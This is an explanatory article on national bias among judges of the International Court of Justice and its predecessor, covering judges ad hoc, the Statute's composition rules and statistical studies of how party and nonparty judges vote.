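# National bias on international courts and the use of nationality balancing to offset it

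## The court, its judges and what counts as national bias

National bias on an international court is the tendency of judges to vote for their own state, or for the state that appointed them, more often than other judges do in the same case. Nationality balancing is one way to offset this bias. It keeps these judges on the bench but uses rules of composition to make their opposing biases roughly cancel out. The main example of both is the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court in The Hague, where fifteen elected judges decide disputes between states. The ICJ inherited its balancing method from the Permanent Court of International Justice (PCIJ), which began work in 1922.

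### What the court decides

Only states can be parties to a case before the International Court of Justice. Under the Statute, the treaty that sets up the court and governs its composition and procedure, the judges can rule on the meaning of a treaty, any question of international law, facts that would amount to a breach of an obligation, and the reparation a state owes. *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges* (Ma and Guo, 2017) lists boundaries, the use of force, property rights and aerial incidents among the most common subjects. The stakes can be large. In October 2021 the court drew the maritime boundary between Somalia and Kenya, and in February 2022 it awarded the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million from Uganda for damage in the war of 1998 to 2003. A judgment binds only the parties to the case, and they cannot appeal.

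The court has no power over a state that has not consented. A state may consent to a single case, sign a treaty that sends disputes to the court, or file a general declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction towards states that have done the same. A government that distrusts the judges can therefore often stay away, which is why the make-up of the bench matters so much to the court's supporters. Donoghue (2022) warned in *Speech of Judge Joan E. Donoghue*, an address she gave as President of the court, that nobody can take states' willingness to accept its jurisdiction for granted.

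### How a case runs

A dispute between states is a "contentious" case, as opposed to a request from a UN body for legal advice. It usually starts when one state, the applicant, files an application against another, the respondent. Two states can also bring a dispute jointly under a special agreement. The International Court of Justice's *Cases* page puts "v." between the states' names in the first kind of case, as in Cameroon v. Nigeria, and a slash in the second, as in Indonesia/Malaysia. A joint case has no natural applicant, which makes it harder to sort votes into "for the applicant" and "for the respondent". Ma and Guo treat Benin as the applicant in Benin/Niger.

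The applicant then files a Memorial setting out its facts, its legal argument and what it wants the court to declare or order. The respondent answers with a Counter-Memorial, and the judges may allow a second round. The International Court of Justice's *Rules of Court* (1978) also give the respondent three months after the Memorial to raise preliminary objections, which are arguments that the court lacks jurisdiction or that the claim is inadmissible. An objection suspends the rest of the case while the judges hear the parties on it. If the judges uphold an objection that covers the whole claim, the case ends. If they reject it, the case goes on to the merits, meaning which party is right about the underlying dispute. They can also find that an objection is too closely tied to the merits to settle early.

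One dispute can produce several votes, sometimes years apart and from different judges. The court found Uganda in breach in 2005 and set the compensation in 2022. It can also order provisional measures, which are urgent steps to protect the parties' rights until judgment. In March 2022, for example, it ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine. Researchers have to decide which of these votes to count and whether to treat two votes in the same dispute as independent evidence.

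### Votes, ties and what outsiders can see

After the hearings, the judges deliberate in private. A majority of the judges present decides every question, and nine elected judges make a quorum. The minutes record the subjects discussed and the results of any vote, but not the discussion itself, unless a judge insists on adding a statement. But the judgment must name the judges in the majority, and any judge may attach an opinion or a short declaration of dissent.

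Outsiders can study bias empirically because they know how each judge voted and any reasons the judge chose to publish, but their studies are limited because they do not know who persuaded whom. The United Nations' *The collective drafting of a decision of the court* describes a process in which all the judges can take part in drafting. A judge could therefore soften a paragraph that goes against the judge's home state and then vote with everyone else, and a count of votes would not detect it.

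The President of the International Court of Justice has a casting vote if the judges are evenly split. The judges elect the President from among themselves every three years by secret ballot, and Iwasawa Yuji of Japan took office in March 2025. A President who is a national of one of the parties does not preside in that case. The Vice-President or the most senior judge available presides instead and holds the casting vote.

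This matters because the judges can split evenly. With everybody present, fifteen judges sit if both parties have a national among them, and seventeen sit if neither does and each adds a judge. If only one party has a national and the other adds a judge, sixteen sit and can split eight to eight. In that case, a President from one of the two states would otherwise have held the deciding vote.

### The rules on who sits

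Five articles of the Statute do most of the work.

- Article 2: the judges must be independent. States elect them "regardless of their nationality" from people of high moral character who qualify for the highest judicial office at home or have recognized competence in international law.
- Article 3: there are fifteen of them, and no two may be nationals of the same state.
- Article 9: the electors must bear in mind that the bench as a whole should represent "the main forms of civilization" and the principal legal systems of the world.
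- Article 20: before taking up their duties, judges declare in open court that they will act impartially and conscientiously.
- Article 31: a judge keeps the right to sit when his or her own state is a party. A party with no national on the bench may choose a judge ad hoc, who sits for that one case and votes on equal terms with the rest.

The UN General Assembly and the Security Council vote separately in these elections, and a candidate needs an absolute majority in both. Judges serve nine-year terms and can stand again.

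Article 2 is in tension with Articles 9 and 31. Electors who disregard where candidates come from cannot ensure that the bench represents the world's legal systems, as Article 9 requires. One can reconcile Articles 2 and 9 by treating the first as a rule about each candidate and the second as a rule about the fifteen judges as a group. *Election of Judges to the International Court of Justice* (2024) presents the two requirements as compatible and credits the system with producing a court of independent, qualified judges. Donoghue's impression, however, is that most governments treat the candidate's nationality as the dominant consideration when they vote.

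If a judge's nationality makes no difference, it is unclear why Article 31 lets the opposing state appoint a judge of its own to balance the bench. The jurists who drafted the PCIJ's statute in 1920 kept this arrangement even though they reported that there was "no danger" of judges favouring their own states. But a committee of the PCIJ's judges, appointed in 1927, wrote that of all the influences on people, "none is more powerful, more pervasive, or more subtle, than the tie of allegiance", and added that the Statute openly recognized this and dealt with it. Donoghue compares the two passages and sees some merit in each. She defends the judge ad hoc mainly as a way to reassure states that the bench will fully understand their arguments, a reason that does not assume votes need to be cancelled out.

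Hernández (2012), in *Impartiality and Bias at the International Court of Justice*, finds a related "discernible pressure" on the elected judges to fulfil a representational role alongside their judicial one. He traces this pressure to the court's roots in arbitration, where the parties pick the people who judge them.

### Independence is not impartiality

Judicial independence and impartiality are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Moving the International Court of Justice from Bilateralism to Serving the Community Interest* (Kirchmair, 2022) takes its definitions of both from the legal scholar Anja Seibert-Fohr. Independence concerns outside influence, such as threats, inducements and interference, while impartiality concerns the judge's own attitudes to the matter in dispute, the parties and their positions.

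A judge can be fully independent and still be partial. If a foreign ministry official telephones a judge and hints at an ambassadorship, the call threatens the judge's independence, even if he or she had no prior view of the case. A judge who has spent thirty years absorbing the home government's understanding of where the border runs may be partial even if nobody ever calls.

The Statute gives judges considerable protection against direct pressure from their governments. Elected judges may not hold political or administrative office or take other professional work, nobody can cut their salaries during their term, and only a unanimous vote of their colleagues can remove them. The ban on other work is not among the conditions for a judge ad hoc. The Statute does much less about loyalties formed over a long career at home. It requires judges to declare that they will act impartially, and it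 allows a judge to step aside from a particular case for "some special reason". Being a national of a party does not by itself require a judge to step aside, since Article 31 expressly lets nationals stay on the bench.

Kirchmair thinks this gap bears on the basic purpose of a judge. Two parties hand over a dispute because they cannot settle it themselves, and each accepts that it may lose. If one of them knew that the judge was closer to the other, it would have no reason to hand the dispute over. Hernández is more cautious about what impartiality can mean. He asks "impartiality in relation to what?" and notes that closeness to a question can distort a judge's reasoning or improve it, since a judge who knows a legal system from within may notice what the others miss. He also finds that the court mostly demands impartiality in the sense of independence from outside influence, which, if he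 is right, makes its standard weakest where national bias would be hardest to see.

### How researchers test for bias

Bias cannot be detected by comparing a judge's votes with the correct legal answers, because nobody has a list of those answers. Many of these cases reached The Hague because lawyers disagreed on the answers.

Researchers therefore compare judges with one another. Ma and Guo start from the null hypothesis (the assumption they test) that only legal considerations, such as the proper reading of a treaty, affect the votes. If that is true, a judge's vote should not depend on whether his or her state is in the case. They call a judge whose home or appointing state is a party a "party judge" and every other judge a "nonparty judge". They then ask whether party judges from state X vote for X more often than the other judges who heard the same arguments.

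For a single case the comparison can be written as a subtraction:

gap = (1 if the party judge voted for X, otherwise 0) − (share of the other judges who voted for X)

In the whaling case that Australia brought against Japan, decided in 2014, twelve judges voted for Australia and four for Japan. One of the four was Judge Owada, who is Japanese; the others came from France, Morocco and Somalia. Three of the other fifteen judges therefore voted as Owada did, so his gap is 1 − 3/15, or 0.8. In Croatia v. Serbia, decided in 2015, fifteen judges rejected Croatia's claim. Judge Vukas, whom Croatia had appointed, and Judge Cançado Trindade of Brazil dissented. Vukas's gap is 1 − 1/16, or about 0.94.

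Neither figure proves that either man was biased. Three judges with no tie to Japan agreed with Owada, and he may have found the Japanese argument better. But a judge who followed only the law should be more favourable to the home state than the rest of the bench in some cases and less favourable in others, so the gaps should average close to zero over many cases and judges. If they are repeatedly positive, that is evidence against the null hypothesis of no national bias.

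Comparing judges within a case also controls for the strength of the home state's case. A judge may always vote for the home state because that state only litigates when it has a strong case. If the rest of the bench votes the same way, the gap between that judge and the others is zero. A raw percentage of votes for the home state doesn't control for this, so it is weak evidence of bias without a baseline.

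The method still requires some judgement. The court often decides several points in one judgment, and a state can win some and lose others. Ma and Guo count a vote as for the applicant if the judge joins a majority that grants all the applicant's requests or the "significant requests", or dissents from a majority that refuses them. Two careful coders could disagree about which requests are significant.

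The nonparty judges who serve as the baseline may also be biased, towards states that resemble or are aligned with their own. This tendency is known as bloc bias. If several of them lean towards X, the party judge will look less favourable to X than he or she is, and if they lean against X, more favourable. The judge chosen by the other side also distorts the baseline, which is a good reason to exclude that judge from it.

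Some insiders reject attempts to identify bias from outside the court. Rosalyn Higgins, a former President of the court quoted by Hernández, wrote that only those in the deliberation room can know what views the judges held and why. Hernández sees no evidence that judges systematically vote their preferences or take instructions from governments, and he points to other influences, such as legal training, earlier careers and loyalty to the court. In *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, Posner and de Figueiredo (2005) tested for bias statistically because the court's defenders and critics contradicted each other and earlier empirical work was ambiguous.

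Higgins has a point about individual judges, since no vote can reveal a motive. The statistical claim is more modest. It concerns whether votes follow nationality or appointment across many cases, and it would hold even if every judge were sincere. A judge may honestly find the home state's argument convincing because it sounds like the law he or she learned as a student, and that judge's vote still adds to the gap.

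### Three possible causes

A consistent gap would still need an explanation, and there are three main candidates.

One source of national bias is a judge's identification with the home state. The 1927 committee described this as the "tie of allegiance" to the land of people's "homes and kindred". It can affect a judge without outside pressure or the judge's awareness.

Career incentives are another possible source of bias. The same committee described the homeland as the great source of "honors and preferments". In *A Theory of International Adjudication*, Posner and Yoo describe tribunals whose judges are appointed by the parties for a single dispute, and say that judges who displease the states "will not be used again". They contrast these "dependent" tribunals with standing courts such as the ICJ, though judges on standing courts may have career incentives too. An elected judge may want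 a second term or a post at home afterwards, and a judge ad hoc may hope for another appointment.

Selection can produce national bias without any loyalty or ambition on the judge's part, because a government can pick someone who already agrees with it and can therefore vote sincerely. This should work best with judges ad hoc, because the government chooses them when it already knows what the dispute is about and can read what the candidates have written on it. National groups of jurists nominate the candidates for elected seats, usually long before anyone knows which disputes will arise, so elected judges can at most be matched to the government's general outlook.

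The remedy depends on which of these is at work. A single term without re-election would weaken one of the career incentives but would not affect identification. Taking the choice of judges away from the parties would address selection, but a judge picked by lot could still identify with his or her country. Under the earlier distinction, career incentives threaten independence, while identification and selection threaten impartiality.

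The ICJ's votes are poor evidence for separating the causes of national bias, because those causes tend to occur together. A judge ad hoc who is a national of the appointing state may identify with it, may want its favour and owes it the seat. The Rules let a party choose a foreigner, which removes the tie of nationality, but the government has still chosen the judge and may choose the same person again.

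## Counts of votes by judges whose own state is a party

The most direct test for national bias is counting how often party judges vote for their own side. The international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht observed in 1933 that PCIJ judges strongly tended to support their own countries, and Manley Hudson reported much the same in 1943. In systematic counts from the 1950s onward, party judges supported their own side roughly 80 to 90% of the time, while the other judges in the same cases split about evenly. Researchers still disagree about whether elected judges favor their own side less than judges ad hoc do, and about whether the tendency is fading.

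### Both courts, 1922 to 1967

*Birds of a Feather* (Chang 2017), a doctoral dissertation on voting at the ICJ, reviews the earlier counts and adds a new one. According to Chang, William Samore was the first to study the question statistically, in 1956. Samore counted votes in 42 contentious cases and 13 advisory opinions that the PCIJ and the ICJ decided between 1922 and 1955. Judges voted for their own side about 80% of the time, with a rate of 69% for elected judges and 90% for judges ad hoc. Elected judges had twice dissented from judgments in favour of their own states, but no judge ad hoc had written a dissent from a judgment in favour of the appointing state.

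Samore's conclusion was stronger than his figures justified. Ma and Guo quote him as writing that it would be unrealistic to expect an international judge to vote against his own country except in "the most isolated of instances". By his own count, elected judges failed to support their country in nearly a third of their votes.

Thomas Hensley's 1968 count covers only the ICJ, with 638 votes on 54 claims between 1946 and 1964. He compared judges whose own state was a party with the rest of the bench and found gaps of 44 and 22 percentage points in contentious cases, though it is unclear from Chang's summary which group of these judges each figure describes. He also concluded that judges ad hoc leaned toward their own side much more strongly than elected judges did.

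Hensley's records were incomplete because the court's judgments before 1978 did not identify how each judge had voted, so he often had to rely on the opinions that judges chose to attach. He could establish 94% of party judges' votes but only 79% of nonparty judges' votes. Judges who joined the majority without writing an opinion are the most likely to be missing from his data, so his baseline probably overstates how often nonparty judges disagreed with one another.

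*Voting Behavior of National Judges in International Courts* (Suh, 1969) covered both courts from 1922 to August 1967. Party judges cast 203 votes. Judges ad hoc cast 119 of these, and 108 (about 91%) went to the state that had appointed them. Elected judges supported their home states about 70% of the time. Suh inferred that elected judges felt more responsibility towards their judicial duties than judges ad hoc did. Close votes were rare, so Suh did not think these leanings threatened the courts' results.

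Suh also read the judges' opinions. In 1948 Igor Daxner, a Czechoslovak whom Albania had appointed, was the only judge to dissent when the court upheld its jurisdiction over Britain's claim in the Corfu Channel case. He argued that Albania had a right to ignore the court because it was not a party to the Statute, although Albania had earlier accepted a Security Council recommendation to take the dispute there. J. J. Caicedo Castilla, Colombia's judge ad hoc in its asylum dispute with Peru, cast eight votes, five of them dissents in Colombia's favour. Suh thought his opinions relied heavily on political arguments, such as the claim that Colombia was defending the general interest of Latin America.

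Arnold McNair, the elected British judge, dissented four times when the majority ruled against Britain, yet Suh lists him among the judges widely regarded as independent. Counting votes does not distinguish his dissents from the five by Caicedo Castilla.

### The ICJ since 1946

Ma and Guo quote a higher figure from Kuijer's *Voting Behaviour and National Bias in the European Court of Human Rights* (1997), which reported that the national judge sided with his own government in almost 94% of disputes, with only four exceptions. Kuijer studied two courts, the ICJ and the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints against European states. Ma and Guo cite the figure while discussing the ICJ, but the passage they quote does not specify the court or the period. If the four exceptions account for the remaining 6%, the figure rests on about 65 votes. It gives rough support to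 the other counts but does not show that the rate has risen since Suh's time.

Posner and de Figueiredo counted votes in the ICJ's contentious cases from 1946 to 2004, and Ma and Guo did the same for 2005 to 2016. The table gives the share of votes for each side. The detailed figures for the earlier period come from the 2004 working paper that preceded Posner and de Figueiredo's published article.

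| Judges | Votes for the applicant | Votes for the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Posner and de Figueiredo: elected judges from that state | 15 of 18 (83%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |
| Posner and de Figueiredo: judges ad hoc appointed by that state | 57 of 63 (90%) | 37 of 41 (90%) |
| Posner and de Figueiredo: nonparty judges | 48% | 47% |
| Ma and Guo: party judges of that state | 15 of 17 (88%) | 16 of 18 (89%) |
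| Ma and Guo: nonparty judges | 119 of 235 (51%) | 116 of 235 (49%) |

In the working paper, judges whose own state was a party cast 143 of 160 votes in total for that state, or 89%. This matches the figure of about 90% that Chang, and also Ma and Guo, take from the published article.

Ma and Guo found 32 cases in the period they studied, but the judges voted on substantive issues in only 18. Of the 35 party judges, 33 were judges ad hoc. The other two, Hisashi Owada of Japan and Bruno Simma of Germany, were elected judges, and each voted for his home state. The newer count therefore provides good evidence about judges ad hoc but almost none about elected judges.

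Thirty-five is a small sample, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the result. If each of these judges had voted by coin toss, the probability of 31 or more votes for their own side would be less than 1 in 500,000.

Strong cases are not a plausible explanation either, because nearly every case has a party judge on each side. If applicants deserved to win 90% of cases and every judge voted accordingly, the applicants' judges would support their own side 90% of the time and the respondents' judges 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. The average would be the same whatever share of cases applicants deserved to win. In both counts, however, the judges on each side supported their own side close to 90% of the time. Strong cases for applicants could explain the votes of the applicants' judges, but would make the votes of the respondents' judges even harder to explain.

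### The four judges who voted the other way

Only four party judges in Ma and Guo's cases voted against their own side, all of them judges ad hoc. In 2008 Gilbert Guillaume, whom France had appointed, agreed that France had breached a treaty on legal assistance with Djibouti. Jean-Pierre Cot, whom Ukraine had appointed, joined the 2009 judgment on the Black Sea boundary, which Ma and Guo score as a win for Romania. Nicaragua's judge ad hoc voted in 2012 to reject Nicaragua's key claims against Colombia, and Burkina Faso's, Yves Daudet, voted in 2013 to reject Burkina Faso's key claims against Niger. The judges were unanimous in all four cases.

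The pattern is stronger when unanimous cases are excluded. Each of those cases had two judges ad hoc, one appointed by each side, so a unanimous decision required one to vote for the appointing state and the other to vote against it, regardless of any bias. Such cases therefore always produce a score of 50% and give no information about bias. Excluding their eight votes leaves 27 party judges in fourteen cases, all of whom voted for their own side.

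Votes by judges whose state lost are the most informative, because a judge whose state won can usually support it by voting with the majority. In Ma and Guo's cases, about three-quarters of the losing states' judges dissented (13 of 17 or 14 of 18, depending on which state counts as the loser in the one case where Costa Rica had no judge). Nonparty judges take the losing side far less often. In Chang's count of claims from 1946 to 2015, the losing side in contentious cases received on average only 11% of their votes.

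Judges ad hoc may also sincerely prefer their appointing state's argument when the law is open to argument, and give it up when the answer is clear. A unanimous bench suggests that the answer was clear. None of these counts has a measure of how arguable each case was that is independent of the judges' votes, so they can't distinguish sincere preference from loyalty.

Three of the four exceptions arose in boundary disputes, where a judgment can give each state part of what it wanted. Another researcher might reasonably score the Black Sea judgment as a win for Ukraine. Cot would then have voted for Ukraine, but Romania's judge would have voted against Romania, so there would still be four exceptions. Mixed judgments are a bigger problem when the judges disagree. A researcher who is unsure which requests were what Ma and Guo call "significant" might decide who won by looking at how the party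 judges voted, which would inflate the count. Nothing suggests that Ma and Guo did this, but their rule allows it.

### Counting by case or by claim

The same arithmetic helps explain why some counts are near 80% and others near 90%. Ma and Guo, who modelled their coding on Posner and de Figueiredo's, record one vote per judge in each case, while Suh and Chang count every claim separately.

Suppose a judgment decides three points. The bench is unanimous for the applicant on the first and for the respondent on the second. It splits on the third, which is the main one, and the judge from each party votes for his own state. A researcher who counts by case would record both judges as voting for their own state, or 100%, while one who counts by claim would record four of their six votes that way, or 67%.

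Chang describes a trade-off between counting votes by claim and counting them by case. Counting by claim uses all the evidence but can give a trivial point as much weight as the main one. Counting by case avoids this but requires deciding which issue matters most. Claims within one case are also poor substitutes for separate cases, because the same judges decide them on the same facts.

Chang finds that at the ICJ from 1946 to 2015, elected judges supported their home states on 78.8% of claims and judges ad hoc supported their appointing states on 79.7%. Both groups supported those states about 30 percentage points more often than nonparty judges did. These rates are lower than Posner and de Figueiredo's, as one would expect from a count that includes many points on which nobody disagreed.

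Suh found a gap of about 21 percentage points between elected judges and judges ad hoc, compared with about three points in Posner and de Figueiredo's figures (87.5% against 90.4%) and less than one in Chang's. Counting by claim cannot be the main reason Suh's gap is so much larger, because Chang also counts by claim.

The period covered is a more likely explanation. Suh included the PCIJ, but Chang did not, and neither did Posner and de Figueiredo. In Chang's figures for the ICJ's first two decades, a period that overlaps with Suh's, the gap is only about four points. This suggests that much of Suh's gap came from the elected judges of the older court. Hensley's result is evidence against this, because he studied only the ICJ, in almost the same years, and still found judges ad hoc much more partisan. The votes missing from his records may partly explain his result, but this is a guess.

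Suh's figure for elected judges also depends heavily on three of them. Judges ad hoc cast 119 of the 203 votes, which leaves about 84 for elected judges. McNair cast fifteen of these, and Robert Finlay of Britain and Dionisio Anzilotti of Italy, both of the PCIJ, cast five each. The three together cast almost 30% of the votes behind the claim that elected judges are more independent.

Posner and de Figueiredo's figure for elected judges is also uncertain because it rests on only 56 votes. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. Elected judges at the ICJ may be somewhat less partial than judges ad hoc, but a difference as large as the one Suh found looks unlikely.

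### Judges whom states choose for their views

Vote counts alone cannot show whether judges favor their own state out of loyalty or because its government chose judges who already agreed with it. Ma and Guo accept this and stress that they have not shown conscious bias. Under either explanation, the opposing state has no reason to expect a different vote.

Chang's data allow a partial test, because states often appoint foreigners. Of 139 appointments of judges ad hoc, only 70 went to nationals of the appointing state. When the Republic of the Congo sued France, it chose a Frenchman, Jean-Yves de Cara. He was the only judge to support the Congo.

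Across the court's history, judges ad hoc who were nationals of one of the parties supported the appointing state 81% of the time, and those from third countries did so 80.3% of the time. Chang concludes that people have long exaggerated the influence of nationality. That seems right for judges ad hoc, since sharing a nationality with a party adds almost nothing once a state has picked the judge. But it does not follow for elected judges, who supported their home states 78.8% of the time even though their governments had not selected them for the case.

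Elected judges share their state's nationality but were not chosen for the dispute, while foreign judges ad hoc were chosen for it but are not nationals of the state that chose them. Each group supports its side about as much as judges ad hoc in general, who usually have both ties. This is odd if one expects the two influences to add up. A single tie may be enough to decide most of the votes that are open to influence, and the remaining fifth of votes may be mostly on points on which the whole bench agrees.

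These comparisons are unreliable. Support from judges ad hoc who were nationals of a party rose from 73% in the court's first two decades to 100% from 1967 to 1984, a jump that a handful of cases can cause. States also choose these judges deliberately, and a government may appoint a foreigner because that person's published views suit it unusually well.

### Is the tendency fading?

Smith (2004) is the main dissenter from the other counting studies. In *"Judicial Nationalism" in International Law*, he examined ICJ votes from the court's first years to 2000 and argued that national bias was never as powerful as alarmists claimed and seemed to be weakening further. He attributes this to changes in nationality itself, which he says have made a judge's passport an "over-simplified and blunt heuristic" for predicting votes. According to Chang, Smith also credits a growing awareness of legal ethics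 and the rise of an international community of jurists.

Chang reports Smith's finding that party judges voted in line with their government's interests about 80% of the time, and that judges ad hoc did so more often than elected judges. Nonparty judges divide about evenly, so a party judge's nationality is a fairly good predictor of the vote. These figures do not support Hernández's description of Smith as refuting any idea of national bias.

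The claim of a decline is weaker still. It rests on a rise from 18% to 24% in the share of party judges voting against their governments. Suh's 18% covers two courts and counts by claim, while Smith's 24% covers one court and counts by case. A more serious problem is that Posner and de Figueiredo, who also counted by case, over nearly the same years and at the same court as Smith, found that only 11% of party judges voted against their own side. If two counts of much the same judgments can differ by thirteen points, a six-point difference between studies with different methods is not good evidence of a trend.

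Chang looked for a trend within a single dataset by plotting how much more often each type of party judge supported their own side than nonparty judges did. The gap stayed flat for judges ad hoc appointed by applicants and for elected judges from respondent states. It grew for elected judges from applicant states and shrank for judges ad hoc appointed by respondents. Chang concludes that there is too little evidence to say that party judges are becoming more independent.

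Smith could still cite the raw percentages in the same dissertation. Elected judges have supported their home states on 73% of claims since 1985, down from 79% in the court's first two decades, and the figure for judges ad hoc fell from 84% to 78%. The recent figures are the lowest of the three periods Chang compares. A modest decline is therefore possible, but party judges would still support their own states far more often than the other judges do.

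Stephen Schwebel, an American who served on the ICJ, objected in 1999 that quite a number of national judges take positions at odds with those of their countries. In a few cases in Chang's data, including ones decided in 1952, 2004 and 2009, elected judges were even less favourable to their home state than nonparty judges were. Such votes are a sound answer to Samore's remark about isolated instances, and a good reason not to presume how any particular judge will vote. The averages already include these votes, so they remain unchanged.

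## Statistical models of votes when the judge's state is not a party

Ma and Guo study nonparty judges because, when each side has a judge who votes for it, the two votes cancel out and the other thirteen to fifteen judges decide the case. Bloc bias among nonparty judges would also be harder to correct, because the Statute lets a party choose a judge to offset one opposing judge but gives it no way to offset several.

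Bias is also harder to detect when the judge's state is not a party, because the judge has no obvious side. Researchers must first decide what would make a judge favour one foreign state over another. They have tested wealth, language, religion, form of government, region, military alliances and voting in the UN General Assembly. Most of these studies find some bloc bias, but their results differ on which ties produce it, and an attempt to repeat the best-known result on newer cases mostly failed.

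### A model of each vote

Ma and Guo used a regression, an equation that estimates how far each of several factors goes with an outcome. It is similar to the one that Posner and de Figueiredo had used on the older cases. A vote for the applicant counts as 1 and a vote for the respondent as 0:

vote = a + b × (applicant's own judge) + c × (respondent's own judge) + d × democracy + e × wealth + f × (same language as applicant) + g × (same language as respondent)

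The letters are numbers that the researchers estimate from the votes. The nationality and language terms are 1 if the description fits the judge and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.2 for f would mean that sharing the applicant's language raises the chance of a vote for the applicant by 20 percentage points, other things being equal. If judges followed only the law, b through g should all be close to zero.

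The equation has no term for the strength of the applicant's case, so a few strong claims by applicants who happened to share a language with many of the judges could look like bias.

Wealth needs a more elaborate measure than a simple match, because two countries can be more or less alike in income. Both studies used this one, and built their democracy measure the same way:

wealth = |judge's state − respondent| − |judge's state − applicant|

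Each term is the logarithm of income per person, so the formula compares ratios instead of dollar amounts. The result is positive when the judge's state is closer in wealth to the applicant and negative when it is closer to the respondent.

Judge Owada of Japan, who sat in Djibouti v. France, is an example. The round figures are $34,000 for Japan, $35,000 for France and $3,000 for Djibouti. The logarithmic gap is 0.03 between Japan and France and 2.43 between Japan and Djibouti. Owada's score is therefore 0.03 − 2.43 = −2.40, so a judge who favoured countries as rich as his own would lean towards France. Owada, however, joined the unanimous finding against France. A judge from any country poorer than Djibouti would score about +2.46, the gap between the two parties. If the parties are equally rich, every judge scores zero and the case provides no evidence about wealth bias.

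### What the older cases show

Posner and de Figueiredo found strong evidence that judges favour states about as wealthy as their own. They found weaker evidence that judges favour states with a similar political system, and even weaker evidence that they favour states with a similar culture. They also tested region, NATO membership and the type of case, among other factors, and found no significant effect.

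The result for region is less surprising given that states in a border dispute usually belong to the same region, so a judge from that region has no regional reason to favor either one.

Posner and de Figueiredo also warned that wealth, democracy and language overlap. Rich states are more often democracies, and many of them share a religion or belong to the same alliances. A vote by a judge from a rich, democratic, mainly Christian country for another such country fits several explanations equally well, so the estimated effect of each trait depends on which others the model includes. The ranking of wealth above democracy and culture is therefore much less certain than the broader finding that nonparty judges tended to favour states like their own. The null result for NATO is also hard to interpret, since a measure of wealth could capture much of what the alliance's members had in common.

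### The newer cases

Ma and Guo tested whether the same pattern held from 2005 to 2016, using 270 votes from eighteen new cases. Nonparty judges cast 235 of those votes. Ma and Guo could not obtain the earlier raw data, so they did not check the original calculations.

The table gives the p-value for each trait, which is the probability of finding a relationship at least as strong as the observed one if the trait had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The p-values in the first column come from equations that each contain only one kind of trait, and those in the second come from a single equation that contains all the traits.

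| Variable in Ma and Guo | On its own | With all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's own judge | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Respondent's own judge | 0.001 | 0.298 |
| Same language as applicant | 0.026 | 0.874 |
| Same language as respondent | 0.001 | 0.069 |
| Similar democracy score | 0.087 | 0.694 |
| Similar wealth | 0.152 | 0.892 |

The effect of wealth, the main finding for the older cases, is not significant in either regression. Democracy has a weak effect on its own, which disappears when the regression includes nationality. Ma and Guo attribute this effect to judges whose own state was a party, because a state always matches itself in democracy. They divided the other judges' votes into six groups, from those closest to the respondent in democracy to those closest to the applicant, and found that votes for the applicant did not rise across the groups. They found the same when they grouped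 the votes by wealth.

The results for the respondent illustrate the overlap problem. With nationality alone in the equation, a judge's link to the respondent lowers the chance of a vote for the applicant by about 40 points. With all the variables included, that figure falls to 17.5 points and is no longer significant, while sharing the respondent's language lowers the chance by 23 points. The two figures still add up to about 40 because the respondent's own judge has both ties, and the equation divides one effect between two variables. The smaller nationality figure is therefore not evidence that respondents' judges stopped being partial.

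Language is the only nonparty tie that still has any support, and the evidence for it is weak. Nonparty judges whose states shared the respondent's language voted for the respondent in eleven of fourteen votes (79%), compared with 47% for other nonparty judges. But judges who shared the applicant's language voted for the applicant in only seven of sixteen votes (44%), slightly less often than the rest of the bench. Ma and Guo found that six of the nine votes against the applicant came from disputes in which both parties spoke the judge's language, so those six are not evidence for or against a linguistic preference. Excluding them leaves seven of ten votes for the applicant, though some of the seven may come from the same disputes and would also have to be excluded.

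A shared language also helped different sides in the two periods, applicants more in the older cases and only respondents in the newer ones. A real preference for one's own language should help both, so the switch looks more like the noise expected from a few dozen votes. Ma and Guo call the evidence on respondents' language strong, but a p-value of 0.069 is too weak to support that description. In their results, nationality alone explains 7% of the variation in votes after the usual adjustment for the number of variables, and the share is still 7% when wealth, democracy and language are added.

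This result does not show that bloc bias has disappeared. Ma and Guo suggest that the end of the Cold War weakened ties of wealth and ideology, and they cite the political scientist Samuel Huntington's prediction that culture would become the main source of conflict. The mix of cases is another possible explanation. Most of the eighteen disputes were between neighbours or states of broadly similar wealth, such as Benin and Niger, Peru and Chile, and Germany and Italy, so the wealth score in those cases is close to zero for every judge. Djibouti v. France was one of the few between a rich state and a very poor one, and the judges decided it unanimously. The earlier dataset was also four or five times as large, which made bias easier to detect.

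### Looking for blocs without choosing the parties' traits first

Chang started with the judges instead of the parties, asking first which judges voted alike between 1946 and 2015 and then whether their countries had anything in common. He left out votes by judges whose own country was a party to the case, and he treated all the judges from one country as a single voter.

Many judges never sat together, which complicates this approach. India and Pakistan both had judges on the court between 1946 and 1966, but never in the same case. Chang therefore measured how often each country's judges agreed with those from the five permanent members of the Security Council, who were on the bench for most of the period.

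| Agreement with judges from | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| China | 66.67% | 90.91% |
| France | 33.33% | 77.78% |
| Soviet Union | 66.67% | 63.63% |
| United Kingdom | 66.67% | 66.67% |
| United States | 100% | 100% |

He then squared the difference in each row, added the squares and took the square root of the sum. For India and Pakistan, this gives a distance of √(587.58 + 1975.8 + 9.24 + 0 + 0), or 50.72. A distance of zero would mean that the two countries' judges had identical rates of agreement with all five benchmarks.

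This solves the problem but has drawbacks. Every Indian figure in the table is a multiple of one third, which suggests that each may rest on as few as three votes. Two judges can also agree with a third judge at the same rate while disagreeing with each other. If one agrees with the American judge on the first five of ten claims and another agrees on the last five, both have a rate of 50%, yet they voted on opposite sides every time. This may not happen often, because Chang compared his distances with the actual agreement between judges who had sat together and found a close relationship.

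He then used a computer program to group the countries. The program starts with each country in its own group and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the distance between their most dissimilar members, one from each group. The result is a tree diagram in which judges who vote alike share a branch.

Across the whole period, Chang found only one clear bloc, the Soviet, Polish and Yugoslav judges, who voted together in advisory opinions (the court's answers to legal questions from UN bodies). In contentious cases he found no voting pattern that matched a region, culture or ideology, and on this point he agrees with earlier researchers who had denied that blocs existed.

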